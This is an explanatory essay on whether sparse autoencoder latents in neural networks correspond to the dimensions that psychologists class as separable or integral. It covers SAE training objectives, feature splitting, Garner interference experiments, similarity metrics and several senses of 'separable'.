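# Do sparse autoencoder features match the dimensions people treat as separate?

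## What sparse autoencoders are and what is being asked of them

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model or an image model. It rewrites that activity as a sum of a few units from a long learned list. Each unit, or latent, receives a short human label such as "past tense" or "Golden Gate Bridge". Researchers use the labelled list to study what the larger model represents and sometimes to monitor or change its behaviour.

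Suppose an SAE trained on an image model yields one latent that is active on red things and another that is active on square things, and someone labels them "red" and "square". Psychologists call two dimensions separable when a person can attend to one and ignore the other. The labels alone do not establish that the model treats colour and shape as separate, or that people do. The SAE might have produced such tidy latents either way, simply because of how it is trained.

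Even the question about the model is harder than it looks, because a property can be readable from a network without being one of its units. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) borrows an example from neuroscience in which a group of neurons represents coloured shapes. One code gives each pairing of colour and shape its own neuron, so three shapes and five colours take fifteen neurons. Another gives each colour and each shape its own neuron, which takes eight, and represents a red square by firing the "red" and "square" neurons together. A simple classifier can detect red in both codes. In the fifteen-neuron code, it adds up the neurons for red circle, red triangle and red square. In Olah's view, that code still has no "red" feature.

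### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each layer it computes a vector of numbers, called the activation, for every token. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, the activation has 2,304 entries. Many image models also compute activations, but for patches of a picture.

Studying an activation one entry, or neuron, at a time works badly because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

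An alternative is to look for directions, which are fixed combinations of many neurons. According to the linear representation hypothesis, each concept corresponds to one direction in the space of activations, and an activation is roughly the sum of the directions for the concepts present, each scaled by how strongly its concept is present. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, illustrate this with generated pictures fed to an image model. They took the activation for a pink ball, subtracted the one for a ball, added the one for an elephant, and got something close to the activation for a pink elephant. The activations for an elephant and for a pink ball also added up to roughly the activation for a picture of both. Ten further examples supported the additive pattern in the model's activations but not in the raw pixels, so the network's processing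 had produced it. Ten examples are a small sample, and the pink elephant result supports only the weak version of the hypothesis, that some concepts are directions, rather than the much stronger version that all of them are.

If concepts are directions, a space with 2,304 dimensions can hold at most 2,304 that are all perpendicular to one another, and a language model plausibly represents far more concepts than that. The superposition hypothesis says that networks represent more concepts than they have dimensions by letting the directions overlap. This causes interference, because reading along one direction also picks up a little of the concepts whose directions overlap with it.

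*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest possible case, with two concepts stored in a single number. The number goes up by 1 when the first concept is present and down by 1 when the second is. Reading positive values as the first concept and negative values as the second gives the right answer on every input except those containing both, where the two cancel to zero. If each concept independently appears in one input in a hundred, both appear together in one input in ten thousand, and the scheme captures about 99% of the variance of each concept. The best purely linear reading captures half the variance, however rare the concepts are. The scheme therefore needs a non-linear step in the reading and concepts that are sparse, meaning absent from most inputs.

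In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on synthetic data and observed this kind of sharing emerge when the features were sparse. They treat a red triangle as "red" and "triangle" occurring together, which works when only one object is in view. If a blue square is added, all four concepts are present and nothing indicates which colour belongs to which shape, a binding problem that the paper sets aside.

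### How the autoencoder works

An SAE tries to undo superposition by finding the overlapping directions from the activations alone. Its encoder turns an activation x into a list of latent values z, and its decoder turns z back into an approximation of x, written x̂:

z = σ(Ex + b)

x̂ = Dz + c = c + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ

Training sets the matrices E and D and the vectors b and c. The function σ turns most entries of z into exact zeros. Column dᵢ of D is the decoder direction of latent i, the vector which that latent adds to the reconstruction in proportion to its value zᵢ. The number of latents, n, is the width of the SAE, and it is usually many times the number of entries in x. In the classic version, training minimises the following quantity, averaged over a very large set of activations:

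‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ)

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term is the sparsity penalty, called an L1 penalty, and λ sets its weight. The decoder directions all have length 1. Otherwise, training could reduce the penalty by shrinking every z and lengthening every d to match, without making the SAE any sparser.

A small example shows the arithmetic. Take an activation with three entries, x = (1.3, 1.5, 1.0), and let c be zero. Suppose the "red" latent has decoder direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the value 2, the "square" latent has direction (0, 0, 1) and the value 1, and every other latent is at zero. Then

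x̂ = 2 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 1 × (0, 0, 1) = (1.2, 1.6, 1.0)

The reconstruction is off by 0.1 in each of the first two entries, so the squared error is 0.02. With λ at 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × (2 + 1) = 0.3, and the total loss is 0.32.

The formula does not refer to colour, shape or any other concept. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, also notes that the objective rewards reconstruction and sparsity, and that whether an SAE recovers a particular structure must be tested separately.

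The main types of SAE differ in how they keep z sparse. A ReLU SAE sets negative values to zero and uses the L1 penalty to push the rest down, which also makes active latents smaller than they should be. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest values on each input and sets all others to zero. A JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each latent, sets anything below it to zero, and is trained with a penalty on the number of active latents instead of their size.

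Latents are labelled after the autoencoder is trained. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic procedure, in which a language model receives texts on which a latent is high and texts on which it is low, and writes down the concept that the high ones share. A language model can then mark further texts for that concept, and the label is scored by how well these marks agree with the latent's actual values, though a good score can mislead. Lamsiyah and colleagues regard a label as a hypothesis about the latent.

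Much of the literature calls a sparse autoencoder's units "features", the same word it uses for whatever the model really represents. Shi and colleagues prefer the more cautious "latents" because the match between the two is what recovery is meant to establish.

### The founding papers

Neuroscientists used sparse coding in the 1990s to model how brains process sensory input. Its current use on language models dates largely from 2023. That October, Bricken and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activations from a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. They focused on one SAE with 4,096 latents and found that many of these had narrow meanings, such as Arabic script or DNA sequences.

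Researchers did not yet know whether the method would work on a model of commercial size. The following May, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied it to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's production models. The three SAEs had roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token (a count called L0), and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. One latent responded to both written mentions and photographs of the Golden Gate Bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text. However, about 65% of the latents in the largest SAE never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

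Bricken and colleagues asked whether models are in some fundamental sense composed of features, or whether features are "just a convenient post-hoc description". They did not take a side, but they found similar features in separate models and took this as a sign that features exist beyond any one network.

### Real factors or products of the objective

On the optimistic reading, latents recover factors that actually vary in the data and that the model represents. The argument starts from the idea that the world is sparse, meaning that any one picture or sentence involves very few of the things it could have involved. Klindt and colleagues support this reading by combining two bodies of theory. One gives conditions under which a network trained on classification represents the underlying factors linearly. The other, compressed sensing, gives conditions under which a sparse list of values can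 be recovered from a shorter list of measurements. If both sets of conditions hold, sparse coding should return the original factors, and a latent for "red" would exist because redness is one of those factors.

On the sceptical reading, latents show what the sparsity objective rewards. In the example above, a single "red square" latent whose decoder direction points along (1.2, 1.6, 1.0) could replace the two latents. That vector has length √5, so one latent with the value 2.24 gives the same reconstruction. The penalty falls from 0.3 to 0.22 and the total loss from 0.32 to 0.24. This reduction is general, because two sides of a right-angled triangle are always longer together than the third. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) contains the same argument about a "red triangle" latent, for colours and shapes that often occur together.

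The number of latents limits how many combinations of features an SAE can have separate latents for. Thirty colours and thirty shapes need 60 latents if the SAE represents colour and shape separately, and 900 if it gives each colour-shape pair its own latent. Most of those 900 would rarely be active. A wide SAE has room for more pairs than a narrow one.

Anders, Neo and colleagues tested the worry directly in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* (2024). They built synthetic data modelled on Olah's coloured shapes, with two features of one kind and two of another, and trained SAEs on a tiny network that had learned to compress it. The SAEs mostly learned the pairings of features, and some still did so when three quarters of the inputs contained only one feature. A commenter on the post weakened this result by showing that in the first dataset, where the two features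 in a pair always had matching strengths, the pairings were the natural axes of the data. One of the authors agreed. The commenter raised a similar objection to the second dataset, in which the strengths varied independently. The experiment therefore shows SAEs following the statistics of the data where these differ from the experimenters' list of factors. Anders and colleagues expect SAEs to learn the separate factors once there are many colours and shapes.

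SAEs that have learned very little can score about as well as fully trained ones on some tests. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B with either the encoder or the decoder frozen at random values, or with each decoder direction kept close to its random starting point. On an automated score for how well labels fit, these constrained SAEs reached 0.87, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. On a test of editing facts in the model, they reached 0.73 against 0.72. The loosest constraint lets a direction turn by up to 37 degrees, which leaves room for some learning, and Shi and colleagues note that certain task-specific tests do distinguish trained SAEs from such controls. Even so, a label that fits well is weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's own units.

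The two readings can both be right, about different concepts. In a toy experiment in *A is for Absorption* (Chanin et al., 2024), an SAE with four latents recovered four independent features perfectly, but no longer did so when one feature could occur only with another. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) supports this mathematically, showing that the objective tends to keep two factors apart when switching one off leaves the other free to take its full range of values. Colour and shape meet that condition in a collection where every shape comes in every colour, but fall far short of it in photographs of road signs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that, without further assumptions, no method that only reconstructs activations can reliably separate two factors that always occur together.

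A "red square" latent may also be correct because, as Shi and colleagues observe, a model may itself merge factors that usually occur together. An SAE that merges them then describes the model correctly but disagrees with the list of factors behind the data. Whether the latent counts as an error depends on what we decide it should match: the factors in the data, the model's own units, or the dimensions that people perceive as separate.

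## Separable and integral dimensions in human perception

Psychologists distinguish separable dimensions from integral ones by how people perform in experiments. Colour and shape are the textbook example of separable dimensions, because people report an object's colour about as fast when its shape keeps changing as when its shape stays the same. People are usually slower to report hue when brightness varies, and brightness when hue varies, so these two are the textbook example of integral dimensions.

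Several research groups noticed this difference in the 1950s and 1960s and gave it different names. Some studied similarity ratings, while others studied how much redundant cues help people or irrelevant ones slow them down. In 1970 the psychologists Wendell Garner and G. L. Felfoldy brought this work together. They argued that a concept defined by a single test only restates that test's result, so integrality should be defined by several different tests that agree. Algom and Fitousi (2016), in *Half a century of research on garner interference and the separability-integrality distinction*, credit Garner with the definition the field now shares.

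### Garner's speeded classification

The best-known tests use two dimensions with two values each, giving four stimuli, such as a red square, a blue square, a red circle and a blue circle. The participant sees one stimulus at a time and reports its colour by pressing one of two keys as fast as possible. The blocks of trials differ only in which of the four stimuli appear.

Only the colour varies in the baseline blocks, one with red and blue squares and the other with red and blue circles. In the correlated blocks the shape changes with the colour, so either property is enough to give the right answer. One of these blocks uses red squares and blue circles, and the other uses blue squares and red circles. In the filtering block all four stimuli appear, and the shape gives no information about the colour. The participant then repeats all the blocks while reporting the shape.

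If the dimensions are separable, the participant can attend to the colour alone. Every block is then the same choice between red and blue, so response times should be equal. If the dimensions are integral, the correlated block should be the fastest, because its two stimuli differ more as wholes, and the filtering block should be the slowest, because the participant cannot ignore the irrelevant variation. The speed-up from baseline to the correlated block is called the redundancy gain, and the slow-down from baseline to the filtering block is called Garner interference.

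The effects are small in absolute terms. In a doctoral thesis, *The Many Faces of Garner Interference*, Burns (2014) had nine people classify colour patches by hue, saturation or brightness. Correct responses took an average of 686 milliseconds at baseline, 672 in the correlated blocks and 741 in the filtering blocks. The redundancy gain was therefore 14 milliseconds and the interference was 55.

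The basic contrast holds up in large samples. In *Sequential Effects in the Garner Tasks*, Lin and Little (2017) tested 99 students on squares that varied in brightness and saturation, and another 99 on rectangles that varied in saturation and the position of a small vertical line. With brightness and saturation, participants were faster in the correlated blocks and slower in the filtering blocks. With saturation and line position, response times did not reliably differ across the three kinds of block. Because of a programming error, everyone in the brightness and saturation group reported brightness, so the experiment shows that saturation interferes with brightness judgments but did not test the reverse.

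Some pairs of dimensions produce one effect without the other, and by 1976 Garner had added two further types to accommodate them:

| Type | Redundancy gain | Garner interference | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separable | No | No | Colour and shape |
| Integral | Yes | Yes | Saturation and brightness |
| Configural | No | Yes | The directions of two brackets |
| Asymmetric | Yes | For one dimension only | The pitch and consonant of a syllable |

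In the configural example, each stimulus is a pair of round brackets, each facing left or right. People find it hard to report one bracket while ignoring the other. They are fastest at picking out the pair that closes to form a rounded shape, so they may be responding to closure, a property the experimenters did not intend to vary. In the asymmetric example, people can report the pitch of a spoken syllable without interference from its consonant, but changes in pitch slow their reports of the consonant.

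### Sorting without instructions

How people group stimuli when nobody tells them which dimension to use also shows how they perceive those dimensions. In 1972 Handel and Imai gave participants sets of stimuli to group as they liked. In a typical set of three, the first stimulus differed slightly from the second on both dimensions. It matched the third exactly on one dimension but differed widely on the other. Participants who grouped the first with the second were sorting by overall similarity, while those who grouped it with the third were sorting by a single dimension. Participants mostly sorted by overall similarity when the stimuli varied in saturation and brightness, and by a single dimension when they varied in size and lightness.

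When people sort things that vary on separable dimensions, they also tend to prefer one dimension. An earlier experiment by Imai and Garner used pairs of dots that varied in position, distance from each other and orientation. About half the participants consistently sorted by distance and about half by orientation, even though the experimenters had made the differences equally easy to see. Garner later took such lasting preferences as another sign of separability. With integral dimensions, people should instead sort by whichever difference is easier to see.

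### Similarity as distance

Ratings of similarity allow a more exact test. The usual approach treats each stimulus as a point in a space and dissimilarity as the distance between points. Johannesson, in *The Problem of Combining Integral and Separable Dimensions*, gives the general formula, known as the Minkowski metric. If two stimuli differ by Δ₁ on one dimension, Δ₂ on the next and so on, the distance between them is

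d = (|Δ₁|ʳ + |Δ₂|ʳ + … + |Δₙ|ʳ)^(1/r)

The exponent r determines how the differences combine. When r is 1, they add up. This is the city-block metric, named after the distance a person walks through a grid of streets. When r is 2, the formula becomes Pythagoras's theorem and gives the straight-line, or Euclidean, distance. As r grows without limit, only the largest difference counts, which is the dominance metric.

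Suppose two stimuli differ by 3 units on one dimension and 4 on the other. Their city-block distance is 3 + 4 = 7, and their Euclidean distance is √(9 + 16) = 5. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, so that each new axis is an equal mixture of the old ones, the same stimuli differ by (3 + 4)/√2 ≈ 4.95 on one new axis and (4 − 3)/√2 ≈ 0.71 on the other. The Euclidean distance is still 5, but the city-block distance falls to about 5.66.

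If Euclidean distances fit people's ratings, they fit equally well however the experimenter rotates the axes, so the ratings give no reason to describe colours by saturation and brightness instead of by two mixtures of them. City-block distances change when the axes rotate, so they can fit the ratings well only when the axes point in particular directions. Those axes are privileged because they reflect how people compare the stimuli, regardless of the coordinates the experimenter used to make them. Separable dimensions have privileged axes because people compare the stimuli one dimension at a time and add up the differences.

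Experimenters can test for this by collecting dissimilarity ratings for pairs that differ on one dimension and using them to predict the ratings for pairs that differ on both. If people rate one difference at 3 and the other at 4, a rating near 7 for the combined difference supports the city-block metric, and a rating near 5 supports the Euclidean metric. The method assumes that a given difference on one dimension looks equally large at every value of the other. Johannesson explains how to check this assumption, since a violation can distort the estimate of r.

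Attneave found in 1950 that the city-block metric fitted similarity judgements of parallelograms varying in size, tilt and colour much better than the Euclidean metric did. Torgerson reported the opposite in 1958 for colour chips varying in saturation and brightness. Shepard proposed in 1964 that each result held for a different kind of dimension, and that the two kinds lay on a continuum. Hyman and Well objected in 1967 that the reasoning had become circular, because researchers sorted dimensions into the two kinds by which metric fitted, which was what the kinds were meant to explain. Hyman and Well gave the same participants the parallelograms and the colour chips, analysed both in the same way, and found the same difference.

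Pigeons show a similar split between separable and integral dimensions. In *Integrality/Separability of Stimulus Dimensions and Multidimensional Generalization in Pigeons*, Soto and Wasserman rewarded birds for pecking at one image and measured how much they pecked at others. The city-block metric best fitted the responses of birds that saw circles varying in size and in the tilt of a line. The Euclidean metric best fitted those of birds that saw an aeroplane turned in depth around two axes, where any other pair of axes would have served as well. The experiment had only four birds in each group, but it suggests that the split does not depend on having words for the dimensions.

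A single metric may not fit people's similarity judgments if they attend to different things from one comparison to the next. In any metric, the direct distance between two points can never exceed the distance by way of a third. People's comparisons of countries appear to break this rule in an example from Tversky, where Jamaica is like Cuba because of their location and Cuba is like Russia because of their politics, but Jamaica is not much like Russia.

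### Pitch and loudness

Cheng and Pachella argued in 1984 that integrality might be an artefact of choosing the wrong dimensions. If people perceive stimuli along different dimensions from the experimenter's, a change on the supposedly irrelevant dimension also changes something they are attending to. They would show interference even if they could separate their own dimensions perfectly.

Grau and Kemler Nelson (1988) examined this possibility with tones that varied in pitch and loudness in *The Distinction Between Integral And Separable Dimensions*. The first of their six experiments was a scaling study. Frequency and intensity can each affect both perceived pitch and loudness, so the researchers adjusted the tones until perceived pitch stayed constant when loudness varied, and perceived loudness stayed constant when pitch varied.

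The next three experiments applied Garner's tests. In speeded classification, the tones produced both a redundancy gain and Garner interference. Without time pressure, participants classified the tones mainly by overall similarity. In the fourth experiment, the Euclidean metric fitted similarity judgements better than the city-block metric. Pitch and loudness therefore counted as integral on all three tests.

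The last two experiments tested whether pitch and loudness were nevertheless the right axes. In the fifth, participants sorted tones that varied along axes rotated to six other orientations, so that each new dimension mixed pitch with loudness. Rotating the axes either increased interference or had no effect. In the sixth, the tones varied in volume and brightness, two other qualities people can use to describe sounds. Interference was greater than with pitch and loudness.

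Grau and Kemler Nelson concluded that pitch and loudness are psychologically real dimensions that people nonetheless process as a unit. This answers Cheng and Pachella for these tones. If mismatched axes had caused the interference, better axes should have reduced it, but none that the experimenters tried did. Privileged axes are therefore not enough to make dimensions separable, because listeners can have them and still be unable to attend to one alone.

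The rotation results partly conflict with the similarity ratings. If listeners' perceptual space were fully Euclidean, every orientation of the axes should have been equally easy. Research on colour produced the same conflict. In 1978 Smith and Kemler found that filtering performance was equal whether the stimuli varied along saturation and brightness or along axes rotated 45 degrees from them. Later experiments, including a large series by Melara, Marks and Potts that covered all pairings of hue, saturation and brightness, found an advantage for the unrotated axes.

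Melara and colleagues inferred that people have immediate access to the individual dimensions, and that interference comes from an additional effect of the whole stimulus. *Processing Integral Dimensions* (Kemler Nelson, 1993) replied that they had interpreted the evidence for privileged axes too narrowly, and that Melara and colleagues' own data contained strong signs of holistic processing. Both sides accept that hue, saturation and brightness are real psychological dimensions. They disagree about whether people perceive the whole colour first and separate it into dimensions afterwards, or have access to the dimensions from the start.

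### Colour, and colour with shape

Garner suggested in 1970 that integral dimensions are ones that cannot exist without each other. For example, a colour patch must have some hue, saturation and brightness. This cannot be the complete explanation, because every parallelogram must have a size and a tilt, and people treat those as separable.

Whether two dimensions are integral also depends on how they are presented. Saturation and brightness are integral within a single patch. In 1968 Hyman and Well split each stimulus into two patches, with the left one varying only in saturation and the right one only in brightness, and people's judgements followed the pattern for separable dimensions. Garner and Felfoldy confirmed this with response times, which did not differ significantly between blocks when saturation and brightness varied on separate chips.

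Shape and colour can belong to the same object and still be separable. In Lin and Little's stimuli, the line lay on the coloured rectangle, and people could still ignore one while judging the other. An object that varies in both shape and colour may therefore have two groups of dimensions, integral within each group but separable between them. Johannesson asked people to compare parallelograms that varied in height, tilt, saturation and brightness. Treating shape and colour as separate spaces, each with its own metric, and adding the two distances generally described the comparisons best. When the stimuli were easy to confuse, however, a single metric for all four dimensions did better.

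Even the textbook pairs of dimensions do not give uniform results. When Burns had nine people classify colours, all nine were slower to report brightness when saturation varied, as expected for integral dimensions. When they reported brightness while hue varied, three were slower and four were faster, and the group showed no significant effect. When they reported hue while brightness varied, four were slower and the other five showed no significant difference. Researchers who average over participants can therefore class a pair as integral even though some participants show no interference.

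Other pairs of dimensions fall between the two types. Bimler, Izmailov and Paramei (2013), in *Processing bimodal stimuli*, asked five people to rate the dissimilarity of bars in five colours and six orientations. The exponent that best fitted the averaged ratings was about 1.3, between the city-block value of 1 and the Euclidean value of 2. Individuals' best-fitting exponents ranged from 0.7 to 3.1. For differences of 3 and 4 units on the two dimensions, an exponent of 0.7 gives a combined difference of about 9.4, and 3.1 gives about 4.5. The exponent of 1.3 therefore did not describe everyone, though five people are too few to establish how common such variation is.

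The outcome of a test also depends on how easily people can tell apart the values on each dimension. If shapes are much easier to tell apart than colours, changes in shape may interfere with reports of colour while changes in colour leave reports of shape unaffected. Melara and Mounts (1993) reversed the direction of interference between printed words and their ink colours by changing how easy each was to discriminate. *Comparative Judgment of Numerosity and Numerical Magnitude* (Pansky and Algom, 2002) reports five experiments in which people compared arrays of numerals either by how many numerals there were or by their numerical value. Interference also depended on the number of values in use, on practice and on motivation.

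### Perceiving and deciding

A person judging a colour first sees it and then decides which key to press, and a second dimension could affect either step. General recognition theory (Ashby and Townsend, 1986) treats the two steps separately. It assumes that the same stimulus produces a slightly different impression each time, so the impressions from repeated showings form a cloud of points in a perceptual space. The person divides this space with a boundary and responds according to which side the impression falls on.

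Take two levels of saturation, A₁ and A₂, and two levels of brightness, B₁ and B₂. Let g(x) be the distribution of perceived saturation for one of the four stimuli. Saturation is perceptually separable from brightness if this distribution does not depend on the level of brightness:

g(x | A₁, B₁) = g(x | A₁, B₂)  and  g(x | A₂, B₁) = g(x | A₂, B₂)

Perceptual separability fails if brighter patches also look more saturated. Decisional separability requires a person to put the boundary between "low saturation" and "high saturation" in the same place at both levels of brightness. It fails if they see saturation accurately but need more of it to call a bright patch "highly saturated" than a dim one. Both definitions apply in one direction at a time, so brightness could be separable from saturation without the reverse being true.

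Garner's redundancy test can make separable dimensions look integral. In a correlated block, the two stimuli differ on both dimensions. Suppose they differ by 3 units on the relevant dimension and 4 on the other. For someone who uses only the relevant dimension, the stimuli are 3 units apart, but for someone who uses a diagonal boundary, they are 5 units apart. The diagonal boundary makes the task easier even if the person perceives the two dimensions independently. Ashby and Maddox therefore expected practised observers to show redundancy gains with separable dimensions, and later found them. Many recent studies have dropped the redundancy test and rely on interference alone.

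General recognition theory needs a further assumption to predict response times. Ashby and Maddox proposed that people respond more slowly when an impression falls near the boundary. Interference could then arise because impressions vary more when there are more stimuli, or because a change in one dimension shifts the perceived value of the other and brings some stimuli closer to the boundary. Either mechanism should also place some impressions unusually far from the boundary, so the fastest responses should be faster in the filtering block than at baseline. Nosofsky and Palmeri tested this prediction in 1997 with tones that varied in pitch and loudness, but found that both fast and slow responses were slower in the filtering block.

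Later models describe how people combine evidence from the two dimensions over time. In experiments by Little and colleagues in 2013, the model that best fit brightness and saturation had a single channel that pools evidence from both. Earlier work on separable dimensions had supported separate channels whose results the person combines afterwards. These models make the idea of perceiving dimensions as a whole precise enough to test against full distributions of response times.

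### What causes Garner interference

The baseline block contains two stimuli and the filtering block contains four, so people may be slower in the filtering block partly because it has more stimuli. People respond quickly when a stimulus repeats, and exact repeats are rarer with four stimuli. In the baseline block, people can also use a shortcut, pressing the same key as before if nothing has changed and the other key if something has. This shortcut fails in the filtering block, where the shape can change while the correct response stays the same.

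The extra stimuli in the filtering block should slow people down with separable dimensions too, unless attention lets them ignore the irrelevant dimension. For example, someone sorting by color who can ignore shape only has to tell red from blue. The number of stimuli may therefore contribute to interference, but how much it does so may depend on whether the dimensions are separable.

Lin and Little divided the interference into two parts, using a method from *Decomposing the Garner interference paradigm* (Dyson and Quinlan, 2010). They measured the interference from irrelevant variation by comparing all trials in the filtering block with those on which the irrelevant dimension stayed the same as on the previous trial. They measured the interference from having more stimuli by comparing the trials without an irrelevant change with the baseline block. Brightness and saturation showed both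 kinds of interference, and the larger part came from the number of stimuli.

Burns added a third dimension to separate the effect of irrelevant variation from that of the number of stimuli. Participants might report brightness while hue and saturation varied together, so that there were still only four stimuli. In the thesis, the additional variation often made people faster than in an ordinary filtering block, which no existing model predicted. *Garner Interference Is Not Solely Driven By Stimulus Uncertainty* (Burns, 2016) used the same kind of design but reported that interference grew when a second irrelevant dimension varied. In both cases response times changed while the number of stimuli did not, so that number cannot be the only influence on them, but the studies leave open whether adding irrelevant variation speeds or slows responses.

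In *The nature of Garner interference*, Niv, Moran and Algom added a new kind of baseline block to separate variation in the irrelevant dimension from the amount of irrelevant information it carries. In two experiments, they found that variation caused the interference, and they found no evidence that information or the number of stimuli had an effect. This conflicts with Lin and Little, who attributed most of the interference to the number of stimuli.

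A more recent theory attributes Garner interference to short-term memory. In *Dimensional Interaction is Driven by Feature Integration*, Fitousi (2023) proposes that people bind the values of each stimulus into a temporary record, which affects how they respond to the next one. If only one of the two values repeats, the old record no longer matches and the response is slower. In Fitousi's experiments, large Garner interference went together with large costs of these partial repeats for integral dimensions but not for separable ones. Both effects shrank as the time between trials grew. This would be hard to explain if interference came only from how people see a single stimulus, since a longer pause doesn't change the stimulus.

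The large replication by Lin and Little supports using interference to distinguish pairs such as brightness and saturation from pairs such as saturation and line position. Interference is weaker evidence that the perception of one dimension changes with the value of the other, because memory, response strategies and the number of stimuli could all slow people down even if they perceived the two dimensions independently.

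### Age and training

Separability can also change over a person's life. Smith and Kemler (1977) considered whether children differ from adults in selective attention because they perceive as integral some dimensions that adults separate. They acknowledged that selective attention data could not settle this, and looked for converging evidence from other tasks. A child who cannot ignore an object's shape may perceive its colour and shape as a whole, or may see them separately but have trouble holding back a response. Millisecond's *Garner Interference Task*, a ready-made version of the test, lists executive control, response inhibition and perceptual integrality among the abilities involved.

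The best-known training experiment with adults is Goldstone and Steyvers's 2001 study. They blended photographs of four faces so that one dimension ran from the first face to the second and the other from the third to the fourth. People have no names for such dimensions and find them very hard to separate, and the faces produced Garner interference. Participants learned to divide the faces into two categories using one of the dimensions, then learned new categories with the boundary rotated by either 90 or 45 degrees. A 90-degree rotation makes the other dimension the relevant one, while a 45-degree rotation makes both equally relevant. Participants were more accurate after the 90-degree rotation, which suggests that training had made the experimenters' arbitrary axes privileged.

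Attempts to repeat this with other stimuli have had mixed results. Blunden, Wang and colleagues (2015), in *Logical-rules and the classification of integral dimensions*, describe one failure with abstract blobs and another with images blended by a different method. Another experiment with blobs succeeded when training began with easy examples and moved gradually towards the category boundary. Blunden and colleagues also point out that Goldstone and Steyvers did not use Garner's tasks after training to check whether the dimensions had become separable. People can have privileged axes and still show interference between them, as the experiments on pitch and loudness showed.

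Blunden and colleagues then examined how people process blended faces of this kind without such training. Their 16 participants sorted upright or inverted faces into two categories, and the researchers fitted models to each person's choices and response times. Some people pooled the two dimensions into a single channel, as with brightness and saturation. Others processed them in parallel and responded as soon as either one was enough to determine the category. Some of the separation that researchers attribute to training may therefore have existed beforehand.

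## What it would mean for a model's features to be separable

In psychology, separability depends on what people can attend to. Researchers in statistics and machine learning use the same word, or a near synonym, for properties of data, activations and SAEs that don't depend on human attention. Readers can easily mistake evidence of one of these properties for evidence of another.

### Five senses of "separable"

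*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) calls a feature separable if some rotation splits it into statistically independent parts, and gives the latitude and longitude of places as an example. Two variables are independent if knowing one gives no information about the other, so that p(a, b) = p(a) × p(b). Whether they are independent depends on which cases are included. In a list of Italian cities, latitude and longitude are correlated because the country runs from north-west to south-east.

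Variables can be independent in the data without being separable for people. For example, an experimenter can make blocks in every combination of size and weight, so that size doesn't predict weight. People who lift two equally heavy blocks still tend to feel that the smaller one is heavier, which is called the size-weight illusion. *Independence and separability of volume and mass in the size-weight illusion* reports two experiments with this kind of design. When people used touch alone, the illusion was associated with failures of both perceptual and decisional separability, as general recognition theory defines them.

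A concept is linearly separable if a flat boundary through the space of activations puts all its cases on one side and everything else on the other. Each latent in a ReLU or JumpReLU SAE is active on one side of such a boundary. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Projecting Assumptions* that these SAEs implicitly assume concepts are linearly separable. A latent in a TopK SAE must also be among the k highest-scoring latents to become active, and these SAEs correspondingly assume that concepts differ in their direction from the origin.

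*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact condition for ReLU SAEs. One latent can pick out a concept perfectly if, and only if, the convex hull of the concept's cases (the smallest region without dents or holes that contains them all) does not overlap the convex hull of all the other cases. If a model places small, medium and large objects in that order along a line, one latent can pick out "large", but no single latent can pick out "medium", because the convex hull of the small and large objects also contains the medium ones. Two latents can pick out "medium" together if one is active on everything above small and the other on everything below large, since only medium objects activate both.

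Machine-learning researchers also call factors disentangled when each has its own unit. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) score two parts of this requirement separately: whether each latent predicts only one concept, and whether one latent is enough to predict each concept. They generated sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and ran them through the open models Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. Most latents predicted only one concept, but the information about each concept was spread across many latents, and a probe generally needed about ten of them to reach its best performance.

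In the last sense, two concepts are separable if an intervention can change one in the model without changing the other. In experiments by Mueller and colleagues, high scores on the prediction tests did not guarantee this kind of separability.

An example can meet any one of these requirements and fail another:

| Sense | An example that meets it | What the example fails |
|---|---|---|
| Selective attention | Colour and shape of road signs | Statistical independence: octagonal signs are nearly always red |
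| Statistical independence | Size and weight of blocks made in every combination | Selective attention: size affects how heavy a block feels |
| Linear separability | "Red" in a code with one neuron per coloured shape | One unit per factor: no neuron stands for red alone |
| One latent per factor | A latent that tracks past tense and nothing else | Selective intervention, if raising it also changes the sentiment |
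| Selective intervention | A direction that changes only the tense | One latent per factor, if the SAE divides that direction among ten latents |

### Values and dimensions

A latent is also a different kind of thing from a psychological dimension. *A Feature-Integration Theory of Attention* (Treisman and Gelade, 1980) uses "dimension" for a complete range of variation that some part of the perceptual system analyses separately, such as colour or orientation. A "feature" is a particular value in that range, such as red or vertical.

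A latent labelled "red" is at best a feature in this vocabulary. Its value rises from zero, when red is absent, to a high number, when red is strongly present. It therefore does not distinguish blue from yellow, whereas people in Garner's experiments had to tell the values of a dimension apart.

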